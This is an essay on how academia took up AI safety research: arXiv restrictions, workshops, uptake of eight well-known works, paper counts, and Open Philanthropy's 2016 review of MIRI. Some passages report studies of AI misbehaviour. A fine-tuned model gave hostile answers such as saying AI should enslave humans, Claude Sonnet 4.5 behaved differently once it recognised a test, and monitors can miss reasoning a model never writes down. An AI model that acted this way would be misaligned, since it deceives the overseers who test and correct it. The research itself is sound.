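Some papers had not been published yet. Lin and colleagues collected their data between July and October 2019, so a preprint from December 2017 had been public for less than two years, barely longer than the 20 months that an ordinary machine-learning paper might need on the rough estimate given earlier. The publication rate fell over the decade. They attribute this to the growing popularity of preprints, but the shorter follow-up for recent papers probably explains part of it.

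Few of the unpublished papers were outstanding. Their median citation count was 1, compared with 10 for the published ones, and 37% had no citations. Publication itself brings readers, so the difference in citations overstates how well referees chose. Lin and colleagues advise authors to release their code, because 80% of preprints with public code were eventually accepted. But the rate for all preprints was 77%, so an evaluator can learn little from the presence of code alone.

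Larivière and colleagues found journal versions of 64% of arXiv papers across all subjects, using a database that leaves out most computer science conferences. Most preprints in any of these fields are thus eventually published. A computer science paper that is still unpublished after five years on arXiv is in a minority, which counts mildly against it unless its authors never submitted it.

### A flood of preprints

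An evaluator shouldn't apply the 77% to a preprint from 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own counts of submissions across all subjects: 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two.

AI tools explain much of the growth. Data & Society, a research institute, reports that arXiv's rejection rate has climbed sharply since 2023, and that the extra papers come mainly from new submitters rather than from established authors becoming careless. Moderators could once spot many weak papers by their bad writing, but a meaningless paper can now be fluent and full of references. Nobody can know for several years what share of these preprints will pass peer review.

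arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions, and they affect people without an institution in different ways.

In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that computer science surveys and position papers need outside peer review before they can be posted. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of surveys a month. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. It had always been reluctant to take such papers, but had made exceptions for interesting ones by researchers it knew. In a discussion started by dw64 (2025) on the forum Hacker News, a reader quotes arXiv's warning that workshop review is not rigorous enough to count.

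This rule is awkward for AI safety, because much of the field's theory began as argument, and workshops are the natural place to present arguments that aren't ready for a conference. Researchers at a wealthy university have an alternative. Stanford authors, for example, can deposit papers that arXiv no longer takes in the Stanford Digital Repository, which gives each one a permanent identifier. Independent researchers can use an open repository such as Zenodo, or a forum, but they won't reach the readers who follow arXiv's daily announcements.

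SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, has been stricter still. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that it turned away most papers on AI for about three months from November 2025, including those that tested AI models or theorized about the future of AI. SocArXiv wanted to relieve its moderators and write a policy.

arXiv added a second restriction in January 2026. An academic email address used to be enough for a first submission, but newcomers now need an endorsement from someone who already publishes on arXiv (Gault, 2026). Some people with co-authors on the site are exempt. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, an author doesn't need an endorsement if they have an institutional address and are registered as one of the owners of a paper that a co-author submitted.

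Researchers without an academic address already needed an endorser under the old rule, so the change mainly affects newcomers at universities. A doctoral student can ask her supervisor, but an outsider has to write to strangers, and arXiv asks people not to send requests to many of them at once. The endorser only has to check that the paper suits the subject and that the author knows the basics, not that the paper is correct.

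In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for a disability accommodation. arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. We can't tell from one complaint how many good papers the endorsement rule keeps out. Someone who already attends AI safety events should find an endorser easily, so the rule mostly harms people with no contacts, who are also the least likely to be noticed on forums and at workshops.

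In May 2026, arXiv introduced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI text. After the suspension, they must get each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. They therefore permanently lose the main benefit of a preprint, which is sharing work before peer review.

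The newest restriction, in effect since 1 October 2026, limits each arXiv submitter to two papers a calendar month. Boboris calls it a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit covers all subjects, and rejected submissions count towards it, but papers that a co-author submits do not. On the astronomy blog In the Dark, telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round it by taking turns to submit.

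A person working alone can't do that, but hardly anyone has more than 24 good papers a year to post. The limit may even help independent researchers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were taking up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers could be held up for days or weeks.

Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap's effect, and submissions might have risen further without it. For most people outside institutions, the rules on endorsement and position papers will matter more than the cap.

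### How workshops become conferences

Workshops bring together people in a young field who care about the same problem, which a preprint server can't do. *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, a guide for new researchers, lists two common reasons for submitting to a workshop: reaching a particular community and having an excuse to attend the main conference.

Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had its own workshop while the field was still unpopular. In 2007 the organisers of NIPS (now NeurIPS) rejected a proposal for a deep-learning workshop, so its supporters held an unofficial one alongside the conference in Vancouver, funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Official workshops followed, and in 2013 Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio launched the ICLR conference. Sutton and Gong record 67 submissions to ICLR in its first year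 and 647 in 2017.

Through the workshops, neural network researchers got to know one another and practiced judging one another's papers. They could therefore start a conference within months of the 2012 competition, whose results settled the argument about neural networks when the workshops had not.

Research on fairness in machine learning moved faster. It began with a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at NIPS in 2014, which the organisers repeated each year. By February 2018 the subject had its own conference in New York. That conference is now ACM FAccT (2026) and has anonymous review and published proceedings. Many of its authors were lawyers and social scientists, and an ordinary machine-learning reviewer would have struggled to judge their papers. A separate conference could recruit referees from all these disciplines.

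AI safety has had workshops for about as long. In January 2015 AAAI, a large general AI conference, hosted one on AI and ethics. There, MIRI researchers and a colleague presented "Corrigibility", a paper on how to design a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. ICML and NIPS hosted workshops called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" in 2016, and NIPS hosted one on aligned AI in 2017. From 2019 AAAI and IJCAI, another general AI conference, hosted regular safety workshops. NeurIPS hosted one on machine-learning safety in 2022, and ICML hosted one on mechanistic interpretability in 2024.

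AAAI then added the subject to its main programme, with a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on alignment in 2025. That was about ten years after the first workshop, whereas deep learning got its own conference after six years and fairness after four. The comparison is loose, because safety researchers had less need of a separate conference. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR were already accepting their experimental papers. Theorists, who had more trouble there, are now building the Alignment Journal.

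Workshops also train reviewers, because their organisers recruit doctoral students who have never refereed for a main conference. When a conference later opens a track on the subject, its chairs can invite them to review. The training could also spread the growing demand for polished papers that Ellison described in economics.

Some fields have used a large, lenient conference for the same purpose. A reader commenting on *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?* (2026) recalls that LREC, a conference on language data and evaluation, welcomed papers that the more selective ACL conferences tended to refuse, and remembers it as full of new ideas. LREC's priority was to avoid missing good papers, even if some weak ones got in. AI safety has a similar need, because tests and datasets are important to it and the Alignment Journal won't normally take them.

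These histories leave out the failures, as the histories of rejected papers did. NeurIPS hosts dozens of workshops every year, and most never become a conference. A single workshop shows only that a few organisers wrote a good proposal. A workshop that keeps returning under new organisers, with authors from groups that weren't there at the start, is a much better sign of uptake.

### Little credit and uneven attention

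A workshop acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality, and hiring committees seldom give it much weight. If a paper still exists only as a workshop version after three years, an evaluator should ask why. The authors may have found a mistake, faced repeated rejection or changed jobs.

When a paper has several versions, the published one is usually the safest to cite. *Please follow the rules for ARR ACL papers* (2026) objects to citing preprints of published papers, because the published version often includes improvements that reviewers demanded. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, asks its authors to check for a published version. For reading, the guide to workshop papers nearly always favors the arXiv version, which authors tend to keep up to date. An evaluator with time to read only one version should choose the latest on arXiv, provided its authors revised it after the reviews.

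Preprints also receive uneven attention. Sutton and Gong point out that arXiv gives small groups and researchers in poorer countries immediate access to new work and a way to publish their own. That is a gain, but posting a paper doesn't guarantee that people will read it. With more than a thousand new papers a day, readers choose partly by the authors' names, their employers and what colleagues recommend online. The hour of posting may matter too. Haque and Ginsparg, whose work Larivière and colleagues review, found that papers from the beginning and end of arXiv's day got more readers and citations than those from the middle.

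An author's fame can then influence peer review, even at a conference with anonymous review, because a reviewer who gets arXiv's alerts may already know who wrote the paper. As a compromise, the programming-languages conference PLDI allowed preprints for 2018 if authors had posted them well before the deadline, and discouraged authors from publicising their work during review. This reduces the problem, but reviewers will still recognise a paper that everyone in their subject has already discussed.

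An evaluator should therefore consider the authors' reputation when interpreting early citations. Thirty citations in six months mean less for a preprint from a famous AI company, which thousands of people see on the first day, than for one by two unknown researchers. If the unknown researchers' preprint has no citations after six months, that may only mean nobody has read it.

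## How quickly academia took up AI safety

AI safety papers became common at the main machine-learning conferences about 24 years after MIRI was founded, and almost all of the growth came at the end of that period. It took between four months and nearly eight years for anyone outside the original group to clearly use a given work. The two works that took longest were theories that nobody could try out on a working AI system.

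### From the fringe to the main programme

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. For years it mainly published essays and ran conferences, and it made technical research its main focus only in 2013, when it took its present name. Academics in 2010 had very little of its mathematics to evaluate, so 2013 is a fairer date than 2000 from which to measure their response.

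A few established academics had taken up the subject by then. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips in a 2003 paper. Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger at a conference panel in 2013. A researcher who entered deep learning in those years recalls that colleagues dismissed Russell, despite his standing, as a representative of an older kind of AI. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

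In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The same year, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley posted "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which restated the worry as five problems that a machine-learning researcher could work on. One was how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it that vases matter. The researcher who had watched colleagues dismiss Russell remembers people becoming polite around this time but still showing little interest in whether AI might kill everyone. He felt they treated him like a member of a cult.

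ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both played down the danger earlier, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The arguments had hardly changed since 2014, but by 2023 anyone with a web browser could watch a model produce false statements or fail to follow instructions. Publicity and better evidence arrived together, so it is hard to say which persuaded academics. Students also took notice, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

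### Eight works and how long they waited

The table below follows eight of the field's best-known works. "Corrigibility", "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Logical Induction" come from the years before large language models became dominant. Functional decision theory is MIRI's rule for how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained software agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) argued that training could produce a model that pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

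The two recent works are experimental. In "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), Anthropic researchers split a small model's internal activity into parts that people could interpret. The 2025 paper on emergent misalignment showed that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general.

| Work | First public version | First peer-reviewed publication | First clear outside use |
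|---|---|---|---|
| "Corrigibility" | October 2014 | none beyond a workshop | November 2016 |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | June 2016 | none | November 2017 |
| "Logical Induction" | September 2016 | July 2017 (short version) | 2023 |
| Functional decision theory | March 2017 | May 2020 | December 2024 |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | December 2017 | April 2019 |
| "Risks from Learned Optimization" | June 2019 | none | May 2021 |
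| "Towards Monosemanticity" | October 2023 | none | April 2024 |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | July 2025 | June 2025 |

The last column involves judgement. It counts only work that builds on the idea, not passing citations or purely critical articles, and there may be earlier, obscure uses of any of these ideas. The works in the sample are also famous, so academia probably took up the typical safety paper more slowly.

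Four of the eight ideas never appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, yet other researchers used all four within about two years. Outside researchers took longest to use "Logical Induction" and functional decision theory, both of which passed peer review in some form. Peer review therefore had little to do with how quickly these ideas spread.

Three of the unreviewed works were mostly argument, and other researchers took up each one by building a small version they could solve or run. "Corrigibility" asked how to design an AI that would not resist being switched off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now an editor of the Alignment Journal, and his colleagues at Berkeley turned part of that question into a game. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12 to that person. Acting without asking is worth −1 on average,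 and switching off is worth 0. If the person will reliably allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, waiting is worth 5 on average. So the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, as long as it is unsure what the person wants and trusts the person to know.

DeepMind researchers did something similar for "Concrete Problems" in 2017, with a set of simple grid games that each tested one kind of unsafe behaviour. "Risks from Learned Optimization" got its test later, when a separate group used a video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. Its trainers wanted it to get the coin, but it had learned to go right, so it often ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. ICML published that work in 2022, three years after the original paper, which still has no peer-reviewed version.

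### Logical induction after ten years

MIRI released "Logical Induction" on 12 September 2016 with an announcement, *New paper* (2016). The paper treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

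This condition forces the reasoner to have sensible beliefs. If, for example, it pays 20 cents for each share in the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, a trader who sells it 1,000 such shares collects $200 and pays out about $100, since roughly one digit in ten is a 7. The trader can repeat this indefinitely with later digits, so a logical inductor must lower its price to about 10 cents, and it does so long before it can calculate the digits themselves. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proved that many other good properties follow from the same condition, including accurate beliefs about the reasoner's own beliefs. They also gave an algorithm that meets the condition, but it is much too slow to use.

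The short version at TARK in 2017 has a different title, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, which may be why the philosopher who criticised the MIRI grant in 2018 missed it. MIRI's web page still lists the full paper as a preprint. No journal version seems to have followed, though MIRI's staff said in 2016 that they were submitting the paper to journals. Outsiders can't tell whether journals rejected it or the researchers lost interest in revising it.

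Few academics have used the theory, and they were slow to take it up. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer developed a related theory for agents that must make decisions as well as assign probabilities. Their agent keeps testing every efficiently computable strategy and follows those that yield as much reward as predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer worked at Carnegie Mellon, but Demski worked at MIRI, so this is only partly outside use. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the theory the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about mathematics. It uses a third name for the theory, "Garrabrant induction", so an evaluator would have to search for that name too.

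*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the field's problems, suggests using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If it runs out of time before finding a proof, the search yields nothing useful. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation and keep adjusting it during the search.

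The sceptic who lost $1,000 betting against MIRI wrote in 2016 that his doubts would probably go away if logical induction "takes off". Ten years later, logical induction has a modest following among theorists, and nobody seems to have found a serious mistake in it. But it hasn't led to a method that anyone uses on a real AI system, and his doubts about its value for safety would still be reasonable.

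### Functional decision theory and its referee

Functional decision theory starts from a puzzle that philosophers have argued about since 1969. A predictor offers someone two boxes, one of which contains $1,000. The other is closed, and contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. According to causal decision theory, the most popular view, the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 whatever the closed box contains.

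If the predictor is right 99% of the time, however, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average and people who take both receive $11,000. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes one box, because it considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a particular answer, and the predictor's forecast depends on that procedure too. The theory doesn't treat every correlation this way. If a brain lesion caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself did no harm, the agent could smoke, because its decision procedure doesn't affect whether it has the lesion.

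Nate Soares of MIRI co-wrote two papers on the theory. He wrote one with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. MIRI announced it in March 2017 (*New paper*, 2017), and the Journal of Philosophy, one of the discipline's leading journals, published it 38 months later as *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). He wrote the other with Yudkowsky, and a philosophy journal rejected it.

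The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the rejected paper's referees, later published his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He writes that he had recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round of revision and still had serious problems.

Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong. Under it, someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed. But he admits that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He says he did not treat his disagreement as a reason to recommend against publication, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals.

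Schwarz's report was more specific. He wrote that the paper switched between two questions: what would happen if the agent took one box, and what would happen if the theory recommended taking one box. He also objected that it said the theory "outperforms" its rivals without settling how to measure performance. He gives the example of a man who knows that having children would make him miserable but thinks his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, so it recommends that he have children and be miserable, while a causal decision theorist would stay childless and happy.

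The most serious criticism was that the theory didn't explain how to reason about what would happen if a decision procedure gave a different answer. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so this is like asking what would happen if 7 were even. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement, so the agent could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the closed box full, or that it would leave it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares described this gap as the main open question, but Schwarz thought they said far too little about it.

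This rejection was much better than the one Merkle received for his puzzles, because Schwarz accepted that the paper made a significant point and objected mainly to its arguments and writing. Meanwhile, another journal accepted a paper on the same theory, so some philosophers were willing to discuss an idea from outside academia. Levinstein's knowledge of the discipline probably helped, though two papers are too few to tell how much.

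Publication did not bring the theory academic acceptance. The philosopher William MacAskill had observed in 2019, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that many people in the rationality community, the online movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, took the theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists did not. He added that academics had said little about it in public. His own verdict was mostly negative.

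In December 2024, Kocurek became the first outsider to make a clear attempt to repair the theory, in a conference paper on the problem of impossible suppositions, *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He is a causal decision theorist and doesn't accept the theory. But he points out that most people don't know exactly what procedure they use to make decisions, so they can suppose they use a different one without supposing anything impossible. The problem returns only for an agent that is certain of its own procedure, such as an AI that can read its own code, and he argues that even this version is solvable. Schwarz had suggested the first step in his blog post, so his public referee report helped another philosopher improve the theory years after the journal had rejected the original paper.

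### Methods that people could run

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gained acceptance much more easily. In it, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a backflip. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A second program learns to score clips so that the scores predict these choices. If two clips score 3 and 2, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability e³ ÷ (e³ + e²), or about 73%. The agent then practises to raise its score. A simulated figure learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

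NIPS published the paper six months after the preprint. By April 2019, researchers in Texas were using the same kind of scoring to train agents that could outperform the demonstrations they learned from. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions, and it became a standard part of training chatbots. Most companies adopted it because it improved their products, so its success is weak evidence that academics had come to share its developers' worries about AI.

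Research on emergent misalignment spread even faster. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers also trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure examples for a class. That model did not develop the harmful behavior. This comparison suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code, and it is the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues found missing from experiments on scheming.

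Betley and colleagues posted a preprint in February 2025 showing that training a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. OpenAI published a follow-up in June that traced the effect to patterns inside the model. Betley and colleagues presented their work at ICML in July, and Nature published a revised version in January 2026 under another title, "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment". Eleven months from preprint to Nature would be quick in most sciences, but by then other researchers had been building on the result for at least seven months.

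The gap between practical and theoretical work could partly reflect when each appeared. Far more people were working on AI safety in 2025 than in 2016, so a good paper was likely to find users sooner. However, "Logical Induction" and the human preferences paper came out only nine months apart, and outside use took almost seven years for the first and less than two for the second. The preferences paper also came from famous organizations, which may have helped. Even so, researchers could try its method for themselves, as they could with ADADELTA but not with a theory of ideal reasoning.

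### Counting safety papers

Counts of the whole field vary widely because there is no agreed definition of what belongs in it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, had to write its own because, as its *How we define AI safety tools* explains, the subject had no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories. Its definition is broad, covering more than existential risk, as Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported. By that definition, safety papers rose from about 1,800 in 2017 to more than 7,000 in 2022, but this was still only about 2% of AI research, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024).

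A narrower count, posted on an effective altruism forum in 2026, covers every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model classified the 55,794 papers from their titles and abstracts and labeled 2,328 as safety papers. It put work on fairness, false statements and general reliability in other categories.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
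|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The two counts differ because they use different definitions and sources. The narrow count includes 585 safety papers across all three conferences from 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon University alone produced 646 in the same years, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, which covers more subjects and many more venues. A claim that academia has neglected or embraced AI safety therefore means little unless it defines AI safety.

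The trend is more reliable than either total, because the narrow count applied one definition to every year. The largest jump came in 2024, when the share of safety papers nearly tripled. Work on most papers at those conferences began after ChatGPT's release, so academics seem to have responded within about one research cycle. The language model that classified the abstracts will have misjudged some, and researchers may have started to mention safety because it became fashionable, but neither is likely to explain a rise from 9 papers to 999.

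The forum project also checked the papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. It found one for 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but for only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve. The project estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, too few to change the result much. By this measure, most published safety research now comes from people outside the community that started the field, which is stronger evidence of uptake than the number of papers.

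Uptake has been very uneven across subjects. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers and agent foundations for 27, or about 1%. The count includes only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers treat agent foundations worse or its researchers submit little to these conferences. Either way, a funder can infer almost nothing from AI safety's new popularity about the academic standing of agent foundations, the field's oldest theoretical agenda.

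Nobody seems to know what share of AI safety research eventually passes peer review. The narrow count contains only accepted papers, and the Observatory's database mixes preprints with journal articles. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a systematic review in Nature Machine Intelligence, looked mainly at peer-reviewed work. It found plenty of research on practical problems and criticised the habit of equating the field with existential risk. Someone who started from the Alignment Forum would find mostly unreviewed posts and might conclude that the field is mainly about existential risk. To calculate a share, researchers would first have to decide whether a forum post, a company report and a conference paper each count as one piece of research.

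### When safety researchers changed their own minds

Safety researchers have sometimes judged their own work before academics did. Mechanistic interpretability is the best recent example. Its most ambitious supporters wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, and from late 2023 many of them hoped to do so with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of a particular city.

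Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on these tools. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team says it made significant tactical errors. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activity with few features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was enough or what a better score meant for understanding the model.

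The team learned more when it tried the tools on practical tasks. Detectors built from a few interpretable features mostly did not work better than ordinary detectors on unfamiliar kinds of text, as the team had predicted they would. The tools also gave poor results when the team tried to make a model forget specific knowledge, though they remained useful for finding unexpected things inside models. In December 2025 the team announced that it had shifted from near-complete reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure success.

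One of its examples was an Anthropic safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time, but had often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They discovered this without a complete account of the model.

A reader objected that researchers who insist on a practical payoff will miss the biggest discoveries, since Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The DeepMind team did not say that fully understanding models was impossible, or ask everyone else to stop trying. Its evidence is stronger against sparse autoencoders, as the team had used them, than against that wider goal.

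Anthropic's team, which had done more than any other to promote that ambition, made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team now gave priority to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were making good progress. The work had also become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor them by reading their output may miss problems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on the new tools, although Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

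Conference acceptances showed little of either change. Interpretability had been the largest category of accepted safety papers since 2023, so an evaluator relying on acceptances would have thought it the field's healthiest agenda just as two leading interpretability teams were dropping their original goal. Papers take months to write and review, so a conference programme partly reflects what researchers believed a year or two earlier. Companies also have reasons to prefer work that helps their current products, while academics can keep pursuing the original goal for longer.

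Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was sceptical of the mechanistic approach to interpretability before the leading teams saw the problem. For that reason, he left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems that he helped write in 2021. After DeepMind's announcement, he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of genius worship for keeping the approach dominant for so long.

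## How outsiders can assess a research agenda before the verdict

Dan Hendrycks doubted mechanistic interpretability years before its leading teams changed course, but a funder in 2021 had no simple way to tell that his judgment was better than theirs. The most thorough published attempt to judge a safety agenda from outside is probably the review of MIRI's research that Open Philanthropy organised in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give MIRI.

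### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months, all on agent foundations. "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" used HOL, a proof-checking program, to study how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself. The other four results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. "Inductive Coherence" offered a method that respects logic, so that two statements known to exclude each other get probabilities that add up to at most 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" offered a method that learns from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π, even when the answers arrive very late. "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft, and MIRI had not yet written up the remaining result, logical induction.

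Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, but found only one outsider with the right background for the HOL paper. No outsider reviewed logical induction, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential for the time being. Instead, Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, heard a presentation on it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

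Open Philanthropy described most of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The HOL paper was the clear exception, because its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Opinions of "Optimal Predictors" varied widely. Overall, the output seemed comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

The funder concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative". Its advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

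Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It thought someone could make a case for any yearly figure from zero to $1.5 million. Besides its view of the research, the amount reflected MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, the shortage of other groups, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy said that in two years it would probably need to see a clearer case for the theory, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

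The weakest part of the review was the choice of papers. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to learn whether more hires would be useful, and wanted to avoid papers Christiano had helped write. Both reasons were sensible, but the result was a poor sample for judging the agenda at its best. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, thought that a different paper, on how agents can learn to predict one another, had at least a 40% chance of impressing outsiders. Open Philanthropy left it out, and a leading AI conference published it that year. Soares later named another paper he might have sent, Andrew Critch's work on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it had been published in 2019.

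### MIRI's predictions and replies

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them. He published his predictions and his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016). The table gives his probabilities for the outside reviewers' opinions.

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | unexcited |
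| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | 57% | 35% | little new, gaps in a proof |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | 65% | 25% | technically impressive |

The four probabilities Soares gave for a good reception add up to 0.63, so he expected one success at most. He got one, but with a paper he had given only a 10% chance. He was better at judging how hard outsiders would be to impress than at guessing what would impress them.

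MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Before the reviews came in, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained that he expected useful safety techniques to have very simple cores, so anyone who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have found the answer themselves. Merkle's puzzles are a good example of a simple idea that mattered. But trivial work also looks simple, and if a group predicts indifference in either case, indifference can't count against it. Open Philanthropy would have learned more from a prediction that could fail, such as that MIRI would prove a particular theorem within a year.

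Some of the disagreements were specific enough for a third mathematician to settle. One reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" wrote that the proofs did not establish the main result. Among other problems, they applied a bound that holds for a number fixed in advance to a number that depended on chance. Similarly, a die has a one in three chance of showing more than 4, but someone who picks the number after seeing the roll can always pick a lower one. The reviewer suspected the proof could be repaired. Soares, who had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect, admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". A colleague posted clarifications that answered at least some of the objections.

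The same reviewer asked why the paper had not used a standard method that trusts each forecaster according to its past record. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to defeat that method. In it, a single coin toss decides a long run of outcomes, so the method repeatedly rewards a forecaster for one lucky guess and becomes wrongly confident. The reviewer had found a real gap in the proof but seems to have missed the example. An evaluator who read only the review would have judged the paper too harshly.

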